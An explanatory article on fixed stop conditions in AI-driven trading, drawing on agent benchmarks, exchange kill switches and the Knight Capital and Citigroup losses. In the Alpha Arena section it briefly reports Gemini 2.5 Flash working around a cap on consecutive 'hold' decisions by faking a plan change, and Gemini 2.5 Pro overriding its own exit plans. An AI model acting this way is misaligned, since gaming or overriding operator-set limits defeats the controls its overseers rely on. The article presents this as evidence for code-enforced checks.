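# Hard-coded stop conditions in AI-driven trading

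## Fixed stop conditions in automated trading

In automated trading, computer programs choose orders for stocks, futures and other instruments and send them to an exchange without a person approving each one. A faulty program can send orders as fast as a working one, so the firms that run these programs, their brokers and the exchanges all use stop conditions. A stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that ends or limits trading when a measured quantity crosses a set value, for example when an order exceeds $20,000 or the loss since yesterday's close reaches 5%.

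Much of the appeal of fixed stop conditions is that they are easy to write and check, and that they work the same way whether a ten-line formula or a large language model generates the orders. This also raises the recurring question of what exactly a stop limits and what, if anything, its owner can conclude from it about the model.

### What produces the orders

The simplest trading programs follow a written rule based on a technical indicator, a number computed from past prices or volumes. A moving average is the mean price over a fixed number of recent periods, recomputed with each new price. The relative strength index (RSI) compares the average size of recent rises with that of recent falls, usually over 14 periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving average convergence/divergence (MACD) is a fast moving average minus a slow one. The two averages usually cover 12 and 26 periods and give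 more weight to recent prices.

A rule-based algorithm might buy whenever the 50-day moving average rises above the 200-day one. Anyone can read that rule, and the same prices always yield the same order. A trained model uses parameters fitted to past data instead of a written rule. It may predict tomorrow's return, but it is hard to tell from the parameters how it will respond to a market unlike those in the data. In a trading agent, a language model decides on trades and can send or propose orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which the system takes in prices and news, stores experience, reasons about what to do, trades, and learns from the result.

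Agents can also write their own rules. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five language models for 30 days on accounts with simulated money and live prices. One of them, GPT-5.4, stored a rule that amounts to not chasing the price when Bitcoin or Ether is near a recent high and its RSI is elevated. The rule uses an indicator but has no set value for it, and the model judges each time whether the rule applies, so it is advice rather than a stop condition.

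### One order, from signal to position

An account might have $100,000 of equity, meaning its cash plus the current value of its holdings. After a signal, perhaps a price crossing its moving average, the model generates an order to buy 300 shares at no more than $50 each, worth $15,000. Code between the model and the exchange checks the order against a list of limits and passes it on. The exchange runs its own checks, then looks for sellers. If it finds only 200 shares at $50, the account has a position of 200 shares, and the other 100 stay at the exchange as an open order, which may still trade later.

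A stop can sit anywhere on that path. A stop at the signal usually checks how old the data is. This matters for slow agents. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each of real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. Each agent acted every 15 to 45 minutes on prices fetched at the start of its cycle, and in a fast-moving market those prices could be out of date before the order went in.

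A rule can also be written into the model's prompt, but this is the weakest place for it. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a rule book in the prompt and had a separate program check the trades. The five models satisfied every applicable hard rule in 61% to 89% of decision rounds. Many breaches of the limit on holdings in a single asset happened because the models made arithmetic errors when adding up existing holdings, new orders and price changes. Nothing the model writes can override a hard limit enforced by code outside the model.

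Most hard limits are pre-trade checks that sit between the model and the exchange. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, covers maximum order size, maximum position and price tolerance, which is how far an order's price may be from the current market price. It recommends that position checks count open orders as well as holdings. If the limit is 600 shares and the account above holds 200 with another 100 on order, the check rejects a new order for 350 because the position could reach 650. A check that counted only holdings would have allowed the order, since 200 plus 350 is 550. FIA also wants systems to refuse any order in an instrument with no size limit set.

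Once the order has traded, the account has something to lose, and limits on losses come into play.

### The four parts of a stop

Every stop condition has a quantity to watch, a threshold, an action and a rule for restarting. The table gives one example of each common type for the $100,000 account. The order-size and daily-loss limits follow Zhao and colleagues' rule book; the other values are illustrative.

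| Type | Quantity | Threshold | Action | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | Value of one order | 20% of equity, here $20,000 | Block the order | None needed; the next order gets its own check |
| Position | Shares held and on order | 600 shares | Block the order | When the total falls |
| Daily loss | Equity against yesterday's close | 5%, here a fall to $95,000 | Cancel open orders, suspend trading | Next session |
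| Drawdown | Equity against its highest value so far | 10%, here $108,000 after a peak of $120,000 | Freeze new purchases | A risk manager's decision |
| Volatility | Price range over five minutes | 3% | Freeze new orders in that stock | After ten calm minutes |
| Stale data | Age of the latest price | 60 seconds | Block the order | When a fresh price arrives |
| Indicator value | 14-day RSI | Above 70 | Freeze new purchases | When RSI is back at 70 or below |

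Whether a fixed stop triggers can depend on the starting point from which it measures losses. In *Prediction Arena*, an account run by a version of Grok 4.20 started at $10,000, peaked at $11,554.85 on 6 February 2026 and stood at $9,278.80 on the evening of 11 February. That was a fall of 19.7% from the peak, 9.0% from earlier the same day and 7.2% from the starting capital, so a 10% stop would have triggered only if it measured losses from the peak. It would have done so before the final fall began, when the account was already 11.8% below its peak. Even so, it might not have prevented that fall. According to Zhang and colleagues, the day's loss came from several correlated bets that settled against the account at once, and a freeze on new orders does not affect bets already placed.

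Rules about price moves can also block sales when a holder might most want to sell. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents on Chinese stocks, has an order engine with price limits of 9.5% in either direction for main-board shares. For a reference price of 20 yuan, the limits are 18.10 and 21.90 yuan. If the stock opens the next day at the upper limit, the engine rejects purchases, and if it opens at the lower limit, the engine rejects sales.

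The rule for restarting trading after a stop is easy to neglect. Cboe Futures Exchange designed one deliberately for the kill switch it added to its web interface in June 2021. According to FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API*, the block lapsed at the end of the trading day, but a firm that wanted to resume on the same day had to contact the exchange's trade desk.

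### Blocking, cancelling, freezing and selling

Traders use "stop" and "halt" loosely for four different actions. One of them, blocking, refuses only a single order. Under Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary*, a firm whose order breaks a pre-order limit can still submit others. A faulty program can therefore keep sending orders as long as each is within the limit.

Cancelling removes open orders from the exchange, such as the order for the 100 shares still waiting for a seller in the example, but does not prevent new ones. Freezing prevents new orders but does not by itself remove open ones. Cboe Futures Exchange therefore made the two into separate settings, "cancelOpenOrders" and "blockNewOrders".

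A kill switch normally blocks new orders and cancels open ones. CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the documentation of the large Chicago futures exchange, puts the time to block new orders at under a second, though the cancellations may take longer. Neither action changes the account's position, so an account that holds 200 shares still loses $2,000 if the price drops from $50 to $40. The account also cannot easily sell the shares, because the exchange refuses new orders during a kill, according to CME Group's *Message Impact*. FIA describes a milder version that accepts orders that reduce risk but refuses those that increase it.

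Cutting the connection does less than a kill switch. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, when the exchange operator's staff close the ports of a disruptive session, the session's working orders stay active unless the firm has enabled a service called cancel-on-disconnect.

The remaining action is to sell the position. When an account's margin level (roughly, its own funds relative to what it has at stake) drops below 10%, the *LiveMACE* rule book requires the immediate sale of the account's riskiest positions until the level recovers. This is the only one of the four actions that removes exposure the account already has, and the only one that sends new orders into the market, at whatever price buyers then offer.

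### Strategy, firm, broker, exchange

The same check can exist at several levels, for different reasons. A strategy-level limit covers one program. A firm-level limit covers the total across all the firm's programs, which can be too high even when each program is within its own limit. A broker limits the orders a customer can send through its market access, and an exchange sets limits for everyone trading on it. In FIA's example of a maximum order size, the trader sets a limit based on how much risk it is willing to take, the broker sets one based on a review of the customer, and the exchange sets one to protect the market from orders too large to absorb.

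Brokers and clearing firms have authority over the traders below them. FIA holds that a trader should not be able to override a kill switch that its broker has activated. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* provides three separate levels: a single trading session, the executing firm, and the clearing firm above it, which guarantees the trades financially. The clearing firm can also set credit limits and choose what happens when they are breached. The options in CME Group's *CME Globex Credit Controls* range from an e-mail to order cancellation. An e-mail does not stop trading, so having a limit in place does not guarantee that a breach will stop it.

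Only the exchange can pause the whole market in an instrument. CME Group's *Market Integrity Controls* describes velocity logic, which suspends a market if a trade occurs more than a set number of points away within a set time. Because such pauses respond only to price, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) concludes that they cannot replace controls inside the trading system. A strategy's own code can also check how old the model's data was.

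FIA treats kill switches as a last resort that depends on someone's judgement, and says they may become redundant if there are adequate pre-trade checks at every level.

### Five constraints around one agent

A design from 2026 shows how these pieces fit together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built Raven-Agent, which trades on the prediction market Polymarket. A contract there pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 35 cents implies a probability of about 35%. The forecasting module, which can be a language model, estimates the probability *p* that a contract will pay. Ordinary code does the rest. It compares *p* with the price *q*, ranks the candidates by expected return per month, keeps at most four and sets the stake for a bankroll *W*:

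stake = ¼ × (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) × *W*

The formula stakes a quarter of the Kelly criterion, the bet size that maximises long-run growth when the true probability is known. It stakes only a quarter because *p* is an estimate. In March 2026 the agent put the chance that crude oil would stay below $100 until the end of the month at 82%, while the market price implied 34.6%. On a bankroll of $10,000, the formula gives a stake of $1,812 based on that single estimate.

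Five constraints then apply to every order, outside the prompt. The paper names them without giving their values, so the figures here are illustrative.

1. A cap on each trade. At $1,500 it rejects the oil bet.
2. A cap on all open stakes together, for example $5,000.
3. A cap on each event. Bets on oil at $100, $105 and $110 are close to being the same bet, and a cap of $2,000 would cover all of them jointly.
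4. A stop-loss on each position, which closes it when the loss exceeds a fixed fraction of its cost. At 30%, a contract bought for 34.6 cents goes on sale at about 24 cents.
5. A drawdown halt, which freezes new positions when (*W*max − *W*) / *W*max passes a threshold, *W*max being the highest value so far. At 15%, an account that peaked at $10,000 stops opening positions below $8,500.

The module also rejects orders based on stale data. It sends the rest as fill-or-kill orders, which trade at once in full or not at all, so there are no open orders to cancel later.

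The drawdown halt has no stated restart rule, but its formula implies that trading resumes if the open positions recover enough to shrink the drawdown. If the stop-loss has already closed all the positions, the bankroll can no longer change, and the halt lasts until someone resets it.

Some of these rules limit losses more firmly than others. A contract paid for in full can lose no more than its price, so the $1,500 cap limits the loss on that trade to $1,500 (plus fees), regardless of the model's forecast. The stop-loss is less reliable, because a contract can settle at zero without ever trading at 24 cents. A cap on each bet also does not limit the total loss from many bets over time. *Prediction Arena* enforced a limit of 15% of account value per market and refused any trade that the account could not pay for, yet all six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi in 57 days.

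Wang and colleagues also applied five trading policies to the same archived forecasts from Raven-Agent, so forecast quality was identical for all five. The forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Betting in proportion to the claimed edge lost 55.5% of the money staked. Flat $10 bets on every forecast with a positive edge lost 10.7%, and flat bets that had passed Raven-Agent's filters lost 4.7%. The full system, which used the same filters with quarter-Kelly stakes, gained 15.9%.

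The sample is small, with 42 trades in the full system, and the confidence intervals for flat bets with and without the filters overlap almost entirely. Most of the gain came with the sizing rule, not the limits. The replay also never tested the stop-loss, because it held positions to settlement or valued them at a fixed date. But the same poor forecaster was used in both a ruinous account and a profitable one, so an account that stays inside its limits, or even grows, is weak evidence about the model. A model guarantee would have to be a justified claim about how the model itself behaves over a stated range of inputs.

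## Halting on a technical indicator

Raven-Agent's constraints depend on the money at risk and the age of the data. A stop condition can also depend on a technical indicator, as in Alpha Arena, a public contest that the American start-up Nof1 first ran in October and November 2025. Each of the six language models received $10,000 in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had to attach exit conditions to every position it opened.

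The models traded perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that follow a coin's price. Traders can use these to go long (bet on a rise) or short (bet on a fall), and can use leverage to take a position larger than the money behind it. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a program sent each model the latest prices, volumes, moving averages, MACD and RSI for six coins every two to three minutes, along with the state of its account. The models got no news and no record of their earlier decisions, apart from the exit plans for their open positions. They could open, hold or close a position but not change its size.

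Each exit plan had a profit target, a stop-loss price and an invalidation condition, which is a signal chosen in advance that voids the plan. Nof1 made these plans compulsory during development, when the models were trading so often for tiny gains that fees used up the profits.

### Exit conditions in one account

On 20 October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, held three long positions.

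| Position | Stop-loss price | Invalidation condition | Reading at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $106,361 | Four-hour RSI back below 40 | 58.7 |
| Ether | $3,888 | Four-hour MACD below zero, or four-hour RSI below 55 | 3.6 and 60.9 |
| XRP | $2.1877 | Bitcoin below $105,000 | $110,857.50 |

Claude had opened the Bitcoin position the day before, buying 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026. The position was worth about $67,000 and the account $10,259, so a 1.5% fall to the stop-loss price would have cost about $1,030, a tenth of the account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time. Bitcoin then reached the $111,000 profit target, and the position closed automatically for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

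These precise-looking conditions depend on choices that the model made freely. When Claude bought, Bitcoin's RSI was 62.6 over seven three-minute periods and 45.4 over 14 four-hour periods, so a rule to exit when "RSI is below 50" would have triggered on the four-hour reading but not on the three-minute one. The limit for Ether was 55, which would have voided the Bitcoin trade from the start.

The limit of 40 was also well inside the indicator's recent range. Of the last ten four-hour readings in Claude's prompt, seven were below 40, and the final four were 40.7, 40.8, 38.6 and 45.4. If Claude had bought at the 40.8 reading with the same condition, the next reading would have voided the trade. That would probably have been a false halt, since Bitcoin reached $111,000 within about a day.

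### What code enforced

Code seems to have enforced the two prices but not the invalidation condition. The profit target triggered an automatic exit. The account data also contain what appear to be order numbers for the stop-loss and profit target of the Bitcoin and Ether positions, which suggests that both were open orders at the exchange. For XRP the same fields contain −1, so that position may have had no such orders.

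The invalidation condition was free text without an order number, and Nof1 describes no program that checked it. In its reasoning, Claude checked the condition itself by comparing the RSI of 58.7 with the limit of 40, and concluded that the trade was still valid. The condition was therefore advice, like the rule GPT-5.4 wrote for itself in *LiveMACE*, although this one had a set value. It also had no restart rule, so a model that closed a trade because of a low RSI could apparently buy the same coin again at the next call.

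Nof1's tests turned up several errors that a simple program would not make:

- Early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read it in the opposite order, although the prompt stated the order explicitly. A model that did this would take an RSI rise from 38.6 to 45.4 for a fall from 45.4 to 38.6, which is enough to trigger a limit of 40.
- GPT-5 was unsure how to apply "EMA20 reclaim", a phrase from its own exit plan. EMA20 is a 20-period moving average that gives more weight to recent prices.
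- A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and set a profit target of "+0.5%" at 4,477.47. The correct figure is about 4,486. The model noticed the mismatch, hesitated and held the position instead of taking the profit.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans and closed positions early more often than the other models.

In another test, Nof1 temporarily allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by issuing a change of trading plan and then going back to holding. Its reasoning showed that it did this because it could not hold a fourth time.

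Even rare errors matter when a model checks a condition this often. If a model misreads its condition once in 1,000 checks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading in 443 checks is 1 − 0.999⁴⁴³, or 36%. A program that computes the RSI and compares it with 40 removes this source of error, though 40 may still be a poor threshold.

### Results and later seasons

The first season lasted 17 days. Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. These figures come from 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article reposted on a Chinese news portal. The returns for Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5 match those in Malik's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (2025). The other losses are less certain. ForkLog's *Four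 Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which used balances posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, puts Claude's loss at 42%.

Exit plans on individual positions did not prevent large losses across the whole account. If each losing trade costs a tenth of the account's current balance, as Claude's Bitcoin trade could have, ten losses in a row leave 35% of the money. Four days into the contest, CryptoPotato's *Which AI is Best for Crypto Trading?* reported that none of GPT-5's last 25 trades had succeeded.

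Nof1 ran a follow-up, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four parallel contests, with $10,000 per model in each. One contest, Monk Mode, imposed strict stop-losses. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, the models lost about a third of the total capital and made a profit in only six of the 32 results. Both figures combine the four contests, so they do not isolate the effect of Monk Mode's stops. The best result was Grok 4.20's 34.6% gain in the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

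SUI Group, which invested in Nof1 in 2026, says the start-up plans to develop its own models for Season 2 and give them web search and more time to reason. The season had not yet begun, according to 新浪网.

Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, from the newsletter magis, calls the public results of AI trading so far "indistinguishable from random".

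### Three meanings of one reading

Suppose the RSI had fallen below 40 while Claude held its Bitcoin position. This could have meant at least three things, each with a different remedy:

1. The trade's premise had failed. Claude bought because it expected the price to keep rising, and the rise had ended. The remedy is to close that position.
2. The strategy had stopped working. Buying coins on rising momentum might no longer make money at all, in which case the remedy is to stop opening such trades.
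3. The market had changed. Prices might be swinging more widely, or all coins falling together, and every strategy on the account might need smaller positions or a pause. Claude's XRP condition was of this kind, since it treated a fall in Bitcoin as "confirming deeper market correction".

The reading could also have been ordinary fluctuation, like the 38.6 before Claude's purchase.

The RSI cannot separate these cases because of how it is computed. If *G* is the average rise over the period and *L* the average fall, then

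RSI = 100 × *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A reading of 40 means that the average rise was two-thirds of the average fall. Rises of $200 and falls of $300 give 40, and so do rises of $2,000 and falls of $3,000, so the reading does not measure how volatile the market is. The formula also does not use the strategy's orders or profits, so it cannot measure whether the strategy still works.

Deciding between the explanations requires other data. Volatility and the correlation between coins can help show whether the market has changed. The obvious evidence about the strategy is its own record of gains and losses, which a drawdown halt uses, but that record takes a long time to become informative.

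### False halts and late halts

A standard result about random walks gives the average wait before a drawdown halt triggers. Let *m* be the strategy's drift, its average return per year, and *s* its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. If the account starts at its peak, the mean time to a first drawdown of size *a* is

(*s*² / 2*m*²) × (exp(2*ma*/*s*²) − 2*ma*/*s*² − 1)

or *a*²/*s*² when *m* is zero. The formula assumes that *m* and *s* are constant, that returns in different periods are independent, and that the account always stakes the same amount of capital.

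A strategy with a drift and volatility of 10% a year each is good by the standards of professional investing. For a 10% halt, 2*ma*/*s*² is 2 and *s*²/2*m*² is ½, so the mean time to a halt is ½ × (7.39 − 2 − 1), or 2.2 years. Every such halt is a false alarm, because the strategy's drift has not changed. If the strategy loses its edge and *m* falls to zero, the mean time to a halt drops to one year.

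A wider threshold makes false halts rarer and detection slower. The table gives mean times in years for four versions of the strategy.

| Halt at a drawdown of | Healthy: drift 10%, volatility 10% | Edge lost: drift 0%, volatility 10% | Losing: drift −10%, volatility 10% | Healthy in a wilder market: drift 10%, volatility 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 15% | 8.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
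| 20% | 24.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 198 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Raising the drawdown limit from 10% to 20% multiplies the time between false halts by 11 and the detection delay by four. The time between false halts grows faster because a healthy account keeps reaching new peaks, and each new peak resets the drawdown to zero. A deep drawdown therefore requires a run of bad luck long enough to outweigh the account's upward drift.

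A 20% halt gives one false halt in 24.8 years, but it leaves a strategy with no edge running for four years on average if the edge disappears when the account is at its peak. If the account is already 10% below its peak, the average remaining wait is three years.

The last column shows why a drawdown, like the RSI, does not indicate its cause. If volatility doubles and the strategy still earns 10% a year, the 20% halt triggers after 1.4 years on average, almost the same as for a strategy that loses 10% a year in a calm market. An owner who sees only that the halt has triggered cannot tell whether to abandon the strategy or trade it in smaller size.

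Firms that run many strategies see false halts more often. With ten independent healthy strategies, each with a 10% halt and an immediate restart, a false halt happens about every 11 weeks. Staff who find nothing wrong each time may begin restarting strategies without checking them. Researchers can count false halts more directly in a simulated market, where they know whether anything was wrong.

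The same arithmetic explains why 17 days of trading provide so little evidence. In that time the healthy strategy would gain 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2%. It would take four years for its average total gain to reach two standard deviations of that total.

### CUSUM

A better test might detect sooner that a strategy has lost its edge. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, is a standard test for a change in a series. It keeps a running score of disappointing results and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

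For a strategy that should earn 10% a year and may have dropped to zero, the reference value is halfway between the two, at 5%. If *r* is the return in the latest period and *k* the reference value for a period of that length, then

new score = max(0, old score + *k* − *r*)

With yearly updates, a return of −3% raises the score by 8 points and a return of 12% then lowers it by 7. In practice a firm would update the score daily. The score cannot fall below zero, so a strategy cannot build up credit in good years that would hide a later failure.

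This score equals the drawdown of an imaginary account that pays a fee of 5% a year. The drawdown formula therefore applies again, with a drift of 5% while the strategy is healthy and −5% once the edge is gone. A threshold of 27.8% gives one false halt every 24.8 years, the same as the plain 20% halt:

2 × (exp(2.784) − 2.784 − 1) = 24.8

With the drift at −5%, the mean time to an alarm is

2 × (exp(−2.784) + 2.784 − 1) = 3.7

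CUSUM thus saves about four months out of four years. A more sophisticated test on the same returns would gain little, because under these assumptions CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same false-halt interval, for the change it is designed to detect. The delay is long because an edge of 10% a year is about 0.04% per trading day, while a typical daily swing at this volatility is about 0.63%.

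A plain drawdown halt is a CUSUM with a reference value of zero, which makes it the best test for a strategy whose drift flips from 10% to −10%. It detects that change in 1.5 years, compared with 1.6 years for the CUSUM above. To choose between them, an owner has to guess how the strategy will fail.

### Thresholds tuned on past data

Developers usually choose a threshold by replaying past prices and keeping the value that would have worked best. This tends to make the chosen rule look better than it is. Suppose a developer combines five RSI thresholds, five indicator lengths and four timescales into 100 rules and tests each on five years of data. Suppose also that none of the rules has any value and that each produces returns with a volatility of 10%. If the 100 results are independent, the best rule will still show an average return of about 11% a year, which looks slightly better than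 the healthy strategy above. Neighbouring thresholds such as 40 and 41 give similar results, so the true effect is smaller, but developers may also try far more than 100 rules.

Drawdown thresholds have a similar problem. A developer might pick a strategy from many candidates because its worst drawdown in ten years was just under 12%, and then set the halt at 12%, so it never triggers in the replay. If the strategy's true drift and volatility are both 10%, the formula gives a false halt every 3.8 years.

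Even without selection, ten years of data leave the drift uncertain. At a volatility of 10%, the standard error of the estimated drift is 3.2 percentage points, so a strategy that appears to earn 10% a year may really earn 5%. With a 20% threshold, false halts would then occur every 8.8 years on average instead of every 24.8.

ThinkAdvisor points out that replaying March 2020 is not a fair test of a trading agent that uses a 2026 model, because the model has already learned how markets moved that month. Its simulated losses are likely to be too small, so a drawdown threshold based on them would probably be too tight. Live trading avoids this problem but produces new data only one day at a time.

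Selling when an indicator reaches its threshold may not improve returns. A rule can correctly detect falling momentum and still sell just before the price recovers.

### Faster signals

Some faults show up much sooner in a system's data and orders than in its profits. A program can check within seconds how old a price is, whether its record of a position matches the exchange's, and how far from the expected price an order traded. These measurements normally vary little, so a fault is easy to detect.

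Order rejections illustrate the difference in speed. Suppose a program sends 200 orders a day, and the exchange rejects 1% of them when the program is healthy and 20% after a fault. A CUSUM can add 3.0 points for each rejection, subtract 0.21 for each accepted order and halt trading at about 14. If rejections are independent, it halts a healthy program at most about once in 24 years and detects the fault within about 40 orders on average, or a fifth of a trading day. Real rejections often come in clusters, for example when an exchange has a technical problem, so a firm would need a higher threshold, but detection would still take only hours or days.

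The errors in Alpha Arena suggest similar checks on the model. A program could have recalculated the Qwen model's "+0.5%" target and immediately refused the plan. It could also compute every invalidation condition alongside the model and count how often the model's reading differs from its own. Claude's Bitcoin trade alone would have given 443 comparisons in less than 16 hours. A rising error count would be a reason to halt the agent even if the account was in profit.

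None of these checks can detect a strategy that has stopped making money but still reads its data correctly and trades at the expected prices. The owner has to detect that from the returns. A drawdown halt limits the strategy's losses while the evidence builds up, provided the account can sell near the threshold.

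## Firm limits that failed at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Faulty orders can ruin a firm in under an hour, whereas it can take years to detect that a strategy has lost its edge. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. Both firms had set limits far below the amounts they then traded.

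### The fault in Knight's router

Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm in October 2013. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could still send child orders but would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

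In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag therefore activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

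Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the 9:30 market open, 212 customer orders activated the faulty code. The router sent millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let almost all of the child orders through.

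Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the router sent even more orders.

### The $2 million limit

Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order went into a holding account, the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, the sum of its long and short positions. By the time the orders stopped, the firm was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The total, about $6.65 billion, was more than 3,300 times the limit.

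Nothing happened when the account passed its $2 million limit, because Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic block. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The tool did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Senior staff saw the position growing at the market open, but they could not quickly tell where it had come from because the account held positions from several sources.

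Knight did have automatic stops elsewhere. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is $10.2 million a minute, close to the "$10 million a minute" that Popper (2012) reported the next day. This is an average, since Knight realised the loss, first estimated at $440 million, by trading out of the positions, according to its statement in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Knight later put its trading losses at $457.6 million and the total cost at $461.1 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

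The size of the position is a better guide to what a connected limit would have saved. If the position grew evenly, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed $2 million in less than a second. The final loss was 6.9% of the gross position, which on $2 million would be about $138,000. A block that took effect after ten seconds would have left a position of about $25 million and a loss of about $1.7 million.

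These estimates are rough, and the actual losses with an early stop would probably have been smaller. Knight's own orders moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, its orders made up more than half of the trading volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. A small position would have affected prices less and cost less to sell.

A $2 million block might also have caused false halts, because ordinary unmatched trades passed through the same account. But a looser connected limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, at a cost of roughly $7 million. Instead, Knight needed a rescue and received $400 million in new capital on 6 August, according to ABI's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error*.

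Knight could have used a simpler check, with no dollar threshold, that compared the shares leaving the router with the shares its customers had ordered and blocked any excess. Another part of its order system had already recorded that the customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

Knight's controls applied to orders before they reached the router. One capped the price of an order at 9.5% beyond the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Knight's compliance review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

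Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for the August losses, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

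### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The Citigroup trader was hedging a client's trade in futures on a world share index by selling the European part of the index. The order-entry system had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created sell orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

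A field on the trader's screen should have revealed the mistake. It multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

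The order-entry system had two kinds of limits. A hard block cancelled an order, and no trader could override it. A soft block showed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The hard blocks applied to individual stocks, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares per order. They removed more than half of the basket by value, and the rest went to a second system, CitiSmart, for execution.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
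|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

CitiSmart began selling at 8:56. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. At 9:07 the trader saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

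The trader had chosen an execution algorithm that spreads orders over the day in line with usual trading volume, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached it. That choice may have protected the market as much as any of the limits did.

### Warnings and blocks

Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, which the firm called "wave notional". The erroneous basket was more than 4,000 times the limit, but the warning depended on the same missing price data. Instead of showing the value, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

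That line was at the bottom of a list of 711 warnings in a single window. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled 40 screens. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which removed only the orders with hard blocks. A final window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

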